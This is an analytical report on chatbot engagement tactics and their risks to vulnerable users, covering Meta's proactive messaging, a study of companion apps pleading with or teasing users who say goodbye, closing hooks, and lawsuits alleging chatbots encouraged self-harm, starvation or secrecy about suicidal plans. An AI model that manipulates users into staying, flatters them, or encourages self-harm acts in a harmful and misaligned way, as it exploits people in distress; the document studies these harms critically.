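A proactive message can bring a subject back while the user is doing something else. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was training characters made with its AI Studio to message users first, as part of a project called Omni. According to guidelines quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the project was meant to provide value for users and help "improve re-engagement and user retention". In a sample message, a character devoted to films asked whether the user had discovered any new soundtracks.

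A Meta character could send an unsolicited message only to someone who had sent it at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and it could follow up only once if the person did not reply, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025). Human reviewers and an internal Meta tool checked the quality of the messages. heise's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request* reports that Meta confirmed the test to TechCrunch.

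The characters also had to avoid controversial or sensitive topics unless the user had mentioned them. This protects only people who have never talked about self-harm. Lena would qualify for a follow-up after her first conversation. A rule based on recent activity can unintentionally select people in distress, because someone who writes forty messages during a bad night passes the five-message threshold, while someone who asks a character two questions about a film does not. The reports include no example of a message about self-harm, and it is unclear whether Meta ever sent one.

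The companion apps Character.AI and Replika have also experimented with contacting users and asking questions to keep them talking, according to SiliconANGLE. One user of Xingye, MiniMax's Chinese app, told Guo and colleagues about switching off its proactive messages. General assistants are becoming more proactive too. Siegler's *Profoundly Proactive* (October 2026) describes a new wave of AI personal assistants and notes that Meta's assistant, Muse, was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after launch.

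An engagement measure could easily influence what these messages contain. In an invented example, a company sends 1,000 people who recently felt low a message about films, and 80 open it. It sends another 1,000 the message "You seemed sad last week. Are you okay?", and 200 open it. If the company judges messages by how many people open them, it will choose the second, even if that message upsets some recipients. One of Guo and colleagues' participants received "are you okay?" while happily singing karaoke, two days after a low mood. No public evidence shows that a company has chosen a message about distress because more people opened it.

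A scheduled check-in works differently if the user asked for it. Someone might want a message every Sunday evening because Sundays are hard for them. The timing then depends on the need they described, and the company has no reason to move the message to the hour that brings the most people back to the app.

### When it is right to ask again

Forgetting has drawbacks too. Participants in Guo and colleagues' study felt cared for when a companion remembered the right thing. One praised a character that asked whether the last batch of jasmine had dried yet, which continued a shared activity without making a show of remembering it. A companion that responded with concern to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts and then never mentioned it again could seem indifferent.

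Safety is a stronger reason for a chatbot to remember. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At their last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk, although many had known risk factors such as earlier self-harm. Unlike a friend or clinician who remembers those factors, a chatbot without memory cannot ask about them when the person seems fine.

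But a good clinician also considers whether the moment is right. Guo and colleagues turned their interviews into five checks for a companion to make before it uses a memory:

- Is the memory still true?
- Has the user ruled the subject out?
- Would using it improve the reply?
- Is there a reason to use it now?
- Does it support what the chatbot is about to infer?

The companion can ignore the memory, use it silently, mention it, or ask permission to bring it up. For Lena's weekend by the sea, silent use might mean suggesting that she invite a friend for one of the days, without mentioning the self-harm.

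The researchers tested these rules as a prompt on five models, using 80 invented scenarios. In one, a student wanted to celebrate finishing an exam. A model without the rules suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the worries about failing, which reminded the student of both. Two AI judges preferred the replies written with the rules, with wins exceeding losses by 15 and 23 percentage points. No users of companion chatbots have judged the replies. In a smaller test on two models, the full prompt beat a version containing only its general advice on conversation by about 6 and 8 points, so the rules about memory may help only modestly.

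The rules are hardest to apply when someone is in danger. Guo and colleagues treat a request not to mention a subject again as binding, which is sensible for an old heartbreak. But if a user said last night that they intended to die, and today wants to talk only about films, fully respecting that wish could be a serious mistake. The more severe and recent the disclosure, the stronger the case for asking about it once more, even if it annoys the person.

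How the chatbot asks also matters. Repeating a hotline number does little for someone who has already refused outside help. In Nepal and colleagues' tests, the chatbots urged users to seek outside help in 8,818 replies after a refusal, but only 2% of those replies asked what was stopping them. The chatbots that stopped suggesting outside help soonest tended to present themselves as the user's support instead. In a useful check-in, the chatbot asks whether the person is safe now, accepts a short answer and makes it easier to reach someone who can help. If it asks the person to describe their despair again, or implies that only the character understands, it may get a longer reply and leave them worse off.

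A company that wants good check-ins therefore needs to judge them by something other than engagement. If Lena replies that she has seen her doctor and is going to bed, the check-in has succeeded, even though the conversation ends there.

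## What chatbots say when a user tries to leave

Companion apps often respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the conversation going. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, found that five popular apps answered 37% of goodbyes with an emotional appeal to stay. In experiments, the same kinds of appeal kept people chatting longer, though apparently not because they enjoyed it.

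### The audit of six apps

A goodbye clearly signals that a user wants to stop, but most conversations end without one. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of chat logs for 60 farewell phrases. They found at least one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older general chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companion chatbots. Longer conversations contained farewells more often, which the researchers took as a sign that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye. But they searched every message, so longer conversations also had more chances to contain a matching phrase.

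In the audit, OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated the user. It chatted casually with a character for four exchanges, then sent a stock goodbye, such as saying it was time to head out. The researchers ran 200 of these conversations on each of six apps. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
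| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

With 200 replies per app, each rate could be off by up to about seven percentage points. The gaps between PolyBuzz and Talkie and between Replika and Character.AI could be due to chance, but Chai's rate is clearly lower than those of the other four. The overall rate is 37% without Flourish, a wellness app the researchers included as a contrast, and 31% with it. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the rate was much higher than his team had expected (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025).

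The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one:

- Premature exit (34%): the chatbot suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- Emotional neglect (21%): it implies that leaving would hurt it.
- Pressure to respond (20%): it presses the user with questions.
- Fear of missing out (16%): it hints at something the user will miss by going. This is a teasing hook.
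- Restraint (13%): the character physically holds the user back or refuses permission to leave.
- Ignoring the goodbye (3%): it carries on as if the user had not said it.

Some of these tactics are easier to call manipulative than others. The most common was premature exit, which includes replies like "Leaving already?" that a friendly host might well say to a guest. Even without that category, about a quarter of the five apps' replies would still count as manipulative.

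### How people responded

To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to send a goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned Jessie's reply, which was either a plain farewell or one of five appeals based on the audit. Participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes.

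In a separate study, the researchers showed 1,137 adults a goodbye and the reply to it from an invented company's app. On a 100-point scale, the participants rated how much they wanted to stop using the app and how legally liable they thought the company was. The table gives the average results of both studies.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Wish to quit | Company's liability |
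|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 58 |
| Teasing hook | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 64 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 76 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 61 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 66 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 76 |

All five appeals kept people in the chat significantly longer than a plain farewell. The teasing hook, in which Jessie said it had "one more thing" to say, had by far the largest effect.

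The paper's abstract gives the increase in engagement as "up to 14×", which does not quite match these averages. People sent 15.7 times as many messages after the hook as after a plain farewell, an increase of 14.7 times the plain-farewell average. The abstract's figure seems to be this increase rounded down. Both multiples are large because hardly anybody wrote again after a plain farewell. In absolute terms, the hook added 3.4 messages and 82 seconds.

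If the appeals worked equally well in the five apps, at the frequencies found in the audit, they would add about half a message per goodbye. Since most conversations contain no goodbye, that might come to a tenth of a message per conversation. This rough estimate suggests that the tactics add little to an app's mean conversation length unless devoted users respond much more strongly than strangers did.

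Many of the extra messages were second goodbyes. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote again after an appeal, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of participants replied politely and 15% objected. Everyone who replied to the teasing hook expressed curiosity, usually briefly, for example by asking what the "one more thing" was.

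### Curiosity, anger and the wish to quit

Participants also rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when Jessie answered their goodbye, and how interested they had been in continuing for pleasure. De Freitas and colleagues used these ratings to test which feelings might explain the extra engagement. Curiosity helped to explain why people sent more messages, wrote more words and stayed longer after the teasing hook. Anger helped to explain why all five appeals produced more messages and words, but not why people stayed longer. This pattern would fit people sending short, irritated replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

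The evidence about which feelings keep users talking is weaker than the evidence that the appeals work, because the researchers could randomly assign the replies but not the feelings. A further experiment with 1,160 adults suggests that curiosity played a small role. Curiosity averaged about 68 out of 100 after a teasing hook and 51 after a plain farewell, while expected enjoyment was about 57 in both cases. But curiosity accounted for only six or seven extra seconds and about 0.3 extra messages, which is less than a tenth of the hook's total effect if that effect was similar to the one in the first experiment. Perhaps people mostly replied because an unfinished remark seems to call for an answer.

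In the same experiment, the hook worked equally well after five-minute and fifteen-minute conversations. A hook can therefore work on a user who hasn't grown attached to a character.

The appeals differ greatly in their risks for the company. Restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond all made people significantly more inclined to quit. Restraint and emotional neglect also raised the company's perceived liability considerably, and premature exit raised it slightly. The teasing hook had no significant effect on either measure. A company that tested these replies and tracked how many users quit might drop the pleading and keep the hook. However, people gave these ratings for an invented app and may not act on them.

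De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing when a hook is manipulating them. They do notice to some extent, since participants rated the hook as more manipulative than a plain farewell. A revised summary of the research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) adds that curiosity has less effect on people who perceive an intention to manipulate them.

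The experiments may underestimate the effect on committed users, since Jessie was a stranger and the participants had not chosen when to leave. Guilt may also matter more in a relationship of several months than in a fifteen-minute chat. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the companion's farewell made her doubt the decision.

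### Where the appeals come from

De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms "actively exploit" goodbyes, but they leave open how the behaviour arises. Their audit recorded the chatbots' replies, and a reply doesn't show whether it comes from training, the developer's instructions or the character's persona.

Engagement training is a plausible source of the teasing hooks that chatbots use when a user says goodbye. Irvine and colleagues at Chai labelled responses by whether the user continued the conversation. Under this label, a plain farewell would nearly always count as bad and a hook would often count as good, so a reward model trained on many goodbyes should learn to prefer hooks.

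Chai, which has disclosed engagement training, had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics. This is evidence against a simple link between engagement training and pleading, but not strong evidence, because Chai may have changed its training since 2023. The researchers also tested Chai and Flourish, the two apps with the lowest rates, through programming interfaces, which may not select replies in the same way as the apps. Talkie's result is more consistent with a link. Its rate was 57%, and its owner, MiniMax, has described training a role-play model on how long users stay.

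A developer could also instruct the model to keep users talking or to let them leave. An instruction to let users leave might explain Flourish's clean record, but Flourish also has a different purpose and sold no premium extras at the time of the audit.

Fiction is another likely source. Language models learn from stories and role-play, in which lovers seldom take a goodbye calmly. The restraint replies, which include stage directions such as grabbing the user's arm, look like this kind of writing. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose at random from popular characters, so the rates partly reflect which characters users preferred.

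One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had dated a Character.AI character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book. When she tried to break up with it, the character tried to stop her by threatening suicide, which brought the subject into the conversation. She said this frightened her and put her off trying another AI relationship. The character's persona is an obvious explanation for the threat, although the company could still have blocked the reply. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are designed to hold on to users, but interviews with users cannot establish what the designers intended.

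A company could tell these explanations apart by comparing the same characters with and without engagement training, then removing the personas and the instructions one at a time to see which removal stops the pleading.

### Closing questions and offers

Even before the user says goodbye, a chatbot can also prolong a conversation by ending its replies with a question or an offer to do more. Chen and Hiniker's participants said this happened constantly. One said that her Replika companion always had something else to ask. Another, who used ChatGPT as a companion, said that when he left for school it would say it wanted to hear about his day that evening.

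The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT for such invitations in 2025. Its researchers wrote 60 prompts in the voices of three teenagers, about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and drugs and alcohol, and sent each prompt 20 times. According to its report, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, 53% of the 1,200 replies were harmful, and 47% of the harmful ones contained follow-up suggestions.

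The group says that some of these suggestions encouraged further engagement on harmful topics. Education Week (2025) went further, reporting that 47% of 638 harmful replies, or about 300, led to a follow-up that encouraged more harmful behaviour. The group's own wording doesn't support so high a number. The 47% is also hard to interpret without the same figure for harmless replies. If ChatGPT ended half of all its replies with a follow-up suggestion, harmful subjects would have had no special effect.

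In October 2025, the group compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, using 120 prompts for each. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue in 99% of cases and GPT-4o in 9%. The researchers accused OpenAI of "trading safety for engagement", two months after the company wrote that its goal was not to hold people's attention. OpenAI replied that the test had missed an early October update, Landymore reported for the news site Futurism.

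A jump from 9% to 99% is too large to be chance, so the newer model clearly behaved differently. The figures are not enough to explain why OpenAI's training or instructions produced this change. An invitation to continue can be the best part of a reply, for instance when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request and asks what has happened. A count of invitations does not distinguish this from an offer of more dangerous advice.

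Benchmarks for these habits are still rough. *DarkBench* (2025) has a "user retention" category, but that category tests whether a chatbot tries to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is. It does not test how chatbots respond to goodbyes, so a model could score well and still end every reply with something meant to keep the user talking.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, define an engagement hook as any tactic that prolongs a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Their examples include cliffhangers and reminders that the chatbot is always available. Engagement hooks are one of nine behaviours in their benchmark, which uses 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations.

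Of the 26 models tested, Grok 4.7 had the lowest overall violation rate, at 13.8% of checks. GPT-6 Astra had 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 had 28.6%, while the Chinese open-weight models stayed at around 60%. Grok 3, from February 2025, had the highest rate, at 67.3%. Developers can evidently reduce these behaviours quickly. The benchmark overstates how common they are in ordinary use, because it uses messages selected because they had caused violations in older models.

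The overall rates are little guide to hooks in particular, because the most common failures were not disclosing that the chatbot is an AI, standing in for human relationships, and flattering the user. Most of the test consists of replies to a single message, so it cannot measure how a chatbot behaves after an hour of conversation, when the user wants to go to bed. Huang and colleagues also tested some conversations of two to five turns. Violations were more common in these, partly because each model had several chances to commit one.

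### When the last subject was harmful

A model writes its closing question from the same context as the rest of its reply, so the question usually concerns the last subject. It might offer to compare worktops after a conversation about a new kitchen, and it could likewise offer to keep talking about food and weight after a conversation about not eating. Training the model to end its replies with an offer could be enough to cause this, even if the developer never trained it to favour harmful subjects.

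One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told his Grok-based companion that he felt a bit down. After he had talked about it and felt better, the companion asked him to say more about how he was feeling now, although he could easily have stopped there. This was a mild case, and he didn't describe it as harmful. If somebody had just calmed down after thinking about self-harm, the same question could undo some of their relief.

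A teasing hook, such as an offer to say one more thing, could reopen a subject less obviously. A language model usually has no specific content planned when it writes the hook, and it generates the rest only after the user asks. If most of the context is about self-harm, the rest may well be about self-harm too, even though the user asked out of curiosity and did not choose the subject.

An appeal based on emotional neglect could be worse for someone who already feels like a burden, because it implies that leaving hurts the chatbot. An invitation to come back and talk about it tomorrow also gives the person a harmful subject to resume. Both points are inferences, because the audit used casual conversations and the experiments did not test goodbyes after a conversation about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

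In some cases, however, a chatbot should ask another question before the user leaves. If somebody has just described an intention to die, a goodbye may be a warning, and the chatbot should not simply wish them a peaceful day. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, chatbots both asked about the user's safety and suggested outside help in 73% of their first replies to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. A coder using the audit's categories could easily mistake such a question for pressure to respond. A rule against asking anything after a goodbye would remove a useful safeguard.

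## What real conversations and court records show

Lawsuits have made public a few real conversations in which a chatbot discussed suicide or self-harm with somebody at risk. This evidence is one-sided, because a complaint contains allegations and the plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote from logs that can contain thousands of messages. As of late October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court dockets published by an app maker.

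### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's owner, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had been role-playing with characters from the television series *Game of Thrones* and had grown attached to one he called Dany. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from a separate case against the same company, retells Garcia's allegations. Sewell's parents noticed his mental health decline sharply a month or two after he started using the app. A character allegedly encouraged him to engage only with it, and he wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without Dany.

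In this account, Sewell voiced suicidal thoughts and the chatbot echoed them. Garcia was more specific in her own complaint, alleging that on at least one occasion after Sewell had mentioned suicide, the character kept bringing it up again. Of the allegations in these cases, this one comes closest to a chatbot returning to a harmful topic. But Garcia did not say how often this happened, and it is unclear whether Sewell had moved on to another topic in between.

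Garcia alleged that the character encouraged her son to kill himself. But in an exchange published by the New York Times in 2024, the character told him not to talk that way and said it would not let him hurt himself or leave it. This reply discourages suicide, but it also treats his death as abandoning the character, much like the appeals companion apps make when users say goodbye.

According to a police report that the Kentucky Attorney General cites, Sewell's last act was to tell Dany that he was coming home. The message does not mention death, so a filter that looks for words about suicide would probably have let it through.

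Garcia blamed the app's design, including its lack of age checks and tools for reporting problems. The defendants responded mainly with legal arguments, saying that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all her claims and that the app was not a product under product liability law. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. A judge let most of the claims proceed, but the parties settled before a court tested the facts.

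Another family's case against Character.AI concerns Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide in 2023 at age 13. She had mentioned 55 times on the app that she intended to kill herself, according to a *60 Minutes* report that the Kentucky Attorney General cites, and the app never notified her parents or sought help for her. The count covers only her own mentions, so it shows how many chances the app had to respond but not how often a character brought up the subject.

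### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, four months later. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, quotes his conversations with ChatGPT at length.

Adam raised the subject himself in December 2024, when he told ChatGPT that he found it calming to know suicide was possible. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". His parents argue that a trusted person might have urged him to get professional help instead.

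They allege that ChatGPT later answered his questions about methods in detail, sometimes adding crisis resources. It allegedly told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to his mother about his pain, and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led his family to stop him. When he said he did not want his parents to blame themselves, it suggested a farewell letter to them and offered to help him write it. When he wrote that he was going to kill himself that night, it gently suggested reaching out for help, then continued the conversation.

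In most of the quoted exchanges, Adam wrote about suicide and ChatGPT continued the subject with sympathy, information or an offer. In their last conversation, it also mentioned a date he had earlier given for his death, which shows that an old disclosure could resurface, but they were already discussing suicide at the time. The lawyers' account of his final months contains no clear example of ChatGPT bringing suicide up again after he had changed the subject.

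The Raines blame several design choices: persistent memory, a human-like manner, sycophancy, constant availability and a tendency to prolong conversations. They also blame changes to OpenAI's instructions for its models. They allege that in 2022 ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI told it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to change or quit the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content and instead asked for extra care in risky situations.

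The Raines infer from these changes that OpenAI was putting engagement before safety. But the instructions are equally consistent with wanting to avoid a flat refusal, which can leave a person in crisis feeling rejected. They also direct the model to stay with the subject while the user is discussing it, but do not direct it to reopen the subject.

In its first statement, in the Los Angeles Times (2025), OpenAI offered sympathy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. In its formal answer that November, it denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had broken its terms of use. The complaint supports the claim about his earlier suicidal thoughts, because it quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But someone who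 is already suicidal can still be made worse, so his history does not settle what effect the conversations had.

### What a count of mentions can show

The Raines' lawyers also published counts from the logs, which Fortune (2025) and other outlets repeated. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50% and 23 above 90%.

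ChatGPT could have mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam without pushing the subject, because chatbots usually write much more than their users do. To take invented figures, if Adam's messages averaged 20 words and ChatGPT's averaged 120, both would have mentioned suicide equally often per word. The count also includes some replies that nobody would object to. If each of the 100 or more referrals OpenAI describes named a suicide hotline, they would account for at least 100 of ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions. ChatGPT also mentioned suicide when Adam asked it directly whether he was suicidal.

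The total of 1,275 is therefore an upper limit on how often ChatGPT reopened the subject by name, and the true number could be anywhere from zero to several hundred. To find it, someone would have to record for each mention whether Adam had just raised the subject, whether the reply was a referral, and whether the conversation had moved to another subject beforehand. The lawyers have quoted extensively from the logs and OpenAI has cited his full chat history, so both sides could do this.

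The lawyers link the instructions of February 2025 to a jump in Adam's use. They allege that it rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, while messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. If "a few dozen" means about 30, his total use also grew tenfold, so the share of his messages about self-harm hardly changed. His use therefore seems more likely to have grown across all topics than to have narrowed to suicide. The growth may have come from his worsening state, changes in the model or the new instructions, and we can't tell which from the timing alone.

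The flags show a similar pattern, rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. If each "chat" was one message, Adam was sending over 2,000 a week by then, and OpenAI's systems were flagging about 1% of them. Either most of his messages were about other things or the systems missed a great deal. Even 20 flags a week from one user should have prompted action, and his parents' complaint that OpenAI took none is stronger than any argument based on the sixfold comparison.

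### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI in January 2026 in a complaint with many passages blacked out. He filed an unredacted version on 7 October, which Horwitz (2026) described for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*.

The filing includes several alleged exchanges from 2025. In one, a user felt bad about their appearance, and the chatbot insulted them and advised them to stop eating. In another, a user said they were considering self-harm and the chatbot encouraged it. A third user emailed the company in March 2025 to report that a chatbot had mocked their mental illness and told them to kill themselves. The company's help centre sent an automated reply saying it would look into the report.

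In the first exchange, the user brought up their appearance and the chatbot introduced starvation. In the second, the user brought up self-harm. It is unclear who raised the subject in the third. These allegations concern what chatbots said when a subject first came up. Horwitz's account includes no count of such replies and no example of a chatbot returning to a subject the user had dropped.

Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are also unclear. It matters a great deal whether they came from ordinary users or from people testing the app, and whether the characters were written to be cruel. Insults seem a poor way to keep users, although the BlenderBot experiment gave some sign that rewarding a chatbot for getting any reply can make it less friendly.

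The Kentucky Attorney General cites an earlier example in which the character is known. In a 2024 investigation, a reporter used an account registered to a 16-year-old to talk to a "pro-anorexia" chatbot, which encouraged severe under-eating and intense exercise. The platform displayed a warning only afterwards, and the conversation could continue. The character's persona is the most obvious reason for the harmful advice in this case.

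Kentucky blames the human-like design, weak age checks and ineffective filters, and alleges that the product "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". The attorney general supports this by pointing out that Character.AI creates new characters in response to demand and market trends, and uses session data to personalise the product and make money. Many consumer apps do the same, so this is weak evidence that the company trained its models to dwell on harmful subjects.

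Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz, but it has said it prioritises users' safety. Google said it played no part in developing the products. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried the app for the news site Android Authority and could not reproduce the alleged behaviour. This was one journalist's informal test, done after the company had added crisis tools, so it is weak evidence of how the app behaved in 2025.

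A coalition of 40 attorneys general filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that several of their states had investigated the company and found possible violations, including minors' exposure to content about self-harm. Only Kentucky had sued the company by then.

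States have also sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, Florida in June 2026 and at least six more on 14 October. Moen had found no rulings in these cases as of 25 October.

### The missing engagement targets

An internal memo or test result could show much more than a transcript, such as whether a company noticed that messages about distress brought people back and then chose to send more of them. No document recording such a choice has become public in these three cases. Neither Horwitz nor Oberoi mentions an engagement target in the unredacted Kentucky filing, and Edelson PC argues largely from ChatGPT's features, its instructions and the growth in OpenAI's value.

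The OpenAI memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users dates from October 2025, six months after Adam's death. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o could not have affected his conversations either, because OpenAI released it about two weeks after he died. Altman also considered the late March version too sycophantic, and Adam could have used that one in his last weeks. But there is no public evidence about how OpenAI's usage goals affected the way either version discussed suicide.

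### What donated conversations show

Lawsuits over-represent the worst outcomes. Chu and colleagues at the University of Southern California analysed a less selective sample of about 47,000 conversation turns. Users of Replika and Character.AI donated 145 of the transcripts, and the other 386 came from the four-week study of GPT-4.1.

An AI model labelled each user message as expressing distress about an outside event, distress from within, a request for help, a strongly held belief or none of these. It sorted each chatbot reply into one of seven groups, including advice, care, follow-up questions, and a single group for boundaries, pushback and referral. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

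The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a chatbot's behaviour and works out a reward that would explain it. The estimate rests on this formula:

probability of reply type *a* after message type *s* ∝ e^(*Q*(*s*, *a*))

*Q* is the estimated long-run value of that reply. Suppose a chatbot answers distress with a question 54% of the time and with advice 20% of the time. The first figure is about *e* (2.7) times the second, so the method gives questions a value one point higher than advice.

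This value describes what the chatbot does, and different kinds of training can lead to the same behaviour. A company might have rewarded long conversations, written an instruction to ask questions, or fine-tuned the model on transcripts of counselling. If all three produced questions 54% of the time, the method would infer the same reward for each. Chu and colleagues state that they cannot recover a platform's training objective. In aggregate, their method also predicted replies about as well as counting how often each type of reply followed each kind of message.

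When users expressed distress that came from within, Replika asked follow-up questions 22 percentage points more often than Character.AI. GPT-4.1 gave advice 30 points more often than Replika, but the difference in how often the two asked questions could be due to chance.

GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions over the four weeks. The rate fell by roughly 25 percentage points from the first week to the last when users' distress came from within, and by about 20 points when it came from an outside event. For distress from within, replies that set a boundary, referred the user elsewhere or pushed back rose by about 11 points, though very few of them were pushback. The kinds of message users sent did not change detectably, so the chatbot does seem to have become less engaged.

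When users expressed distress that came from within, Replika asked those at high psychological risk follow-up questions 26 percentage points more often than it asked others. An engagement reward that singled out vulnerable people might produce this pattern, but a good counsellor would probably ask them more questions too. The comparison was also one of hundreds made, rests on only 47 conversations, and did not pass the researchers' stricter test for chance findings. Replika agreed with the high-risk users' beliefs less often, which does not fit easily with the idea that it simply tells vulnerable people what they want to hear.

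The audit cannot detect a return to an earlier topic because it assesses each reply only in relation to the user's latest message. It therefore counts a question that reopens a crisis from the day before the same as one that follows up on what the user has just written. The researchers also removed role-play unconnected with the user's real identity, which may have excluded conversations like some of Sewell's.

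### When a chatbot stops inviting talk

Chu and colleagues regard asking fewer questions as a failing, because questions can help people work through distress instead of repeatedly going over it. Researchers at Sentio University, which trains therapists, and UL Research Institutes take a similar view. *New Sentio Research* describes how 43 therapists and trainees role-played five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open general-purpose model. Each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, one at a time, and the therapists assessed 829 replies.

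The model invited the user to keep talking in only 14% of replies. It was about one-sixth as likely to do so after the seventh disclosure as after the first. It nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to reach out to someone, and it acknowledged the risk more often as the conversation went on. But it named a specific resource, such as a crisis line, in only 41% of replies.

These results come from one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders in which a client could disclose the seven facts. They do show that a language model does not inevitably draw people deeper into talk about suicide. OLMo-2-32b tended to end discussion of the subject, while ChatGPT continued it in the exchanges that Adam's parents quote. Differences in training and instructions are a likely reason, but a therapist's script and a teenager's months of conversation also differ in many other ways.

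The therapists judged the model against clinical guidelines, under which an invitation to continue is good practice. Sentio University notes that a clinician who asks a patient about suicide does not put the thought in the patient's head and may even ease it. A large meta-analysis also found that treatments that addressed suicidal thoughts explicitly worked better than those that avoided them. If this holds for chatbots, a bot does not cause harm merely by asking about suicide.

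However, a clinician asks about suicide to assess the danger, listens to the answer and can then arrange help. The clinical research does not cover a chatbot character that mentions suicide every night and cannot act on the reply. The finding is good evidence against a rule that chatbots should never raise the subject, but it gives little reason to think they can safely raise it any number of times.

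### Heavy use and loneliness

Any harm from dwelling on a subject might build up over months, so studies that follow people over time are more useful than single conversations. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed more than 3 million conversations, surveyed over 4,000 users and ran a 28-day trial with nearly 1,000 people. Participants who used ChatGPT most tended to be lonelier, socialise less and show more signs of emotional dependence. A small group of users accounted for a large share of the most emotional conversations.

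The trial randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but they chose how much to chat. The link between heavy use and loneliness is therefore a correlation, like the one in the Gallup survey.

Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to testing cause and effect. In trials with more than 3,500 people, they randomly varied how strongly a chatbot tried to build a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less, but grew more attached and keener to seek AI companionship. Use over that period brought no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health.

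This is good evidence that a design choice can make people want a chatbot more without making them happier. It fits the experiments on goodbyes, in which people stayed longer, though apparently not for pleasure. But neither study tested whether the chatbot returned to the topics of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and an average over thousands of volunteers can hide serious harm to a few.

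Judging chatbots by court records alone can also hide serious benefits, because people whom a chatbot helped don't appear in lawsuits. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Their accounts cannot show what would have happened otherwise, and people whom the app had harmed may have been less likely to take part.

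### Other explanations for the cases

Several things besides an engagement reward could explain the conversations in the lawsuits. Complete chat logs could help distinguish between the possible causes, because each would produce a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | What complete logs should show |
|---|---|
| The user raises the subject | Most of the chatbot's mentions closely follow one by the user |
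| The persona carries the subject | The same model brings it up more as some characters than as others |
| The chatbot is too agreeable | It endorses hopeless statements but drops the subject when the user does |
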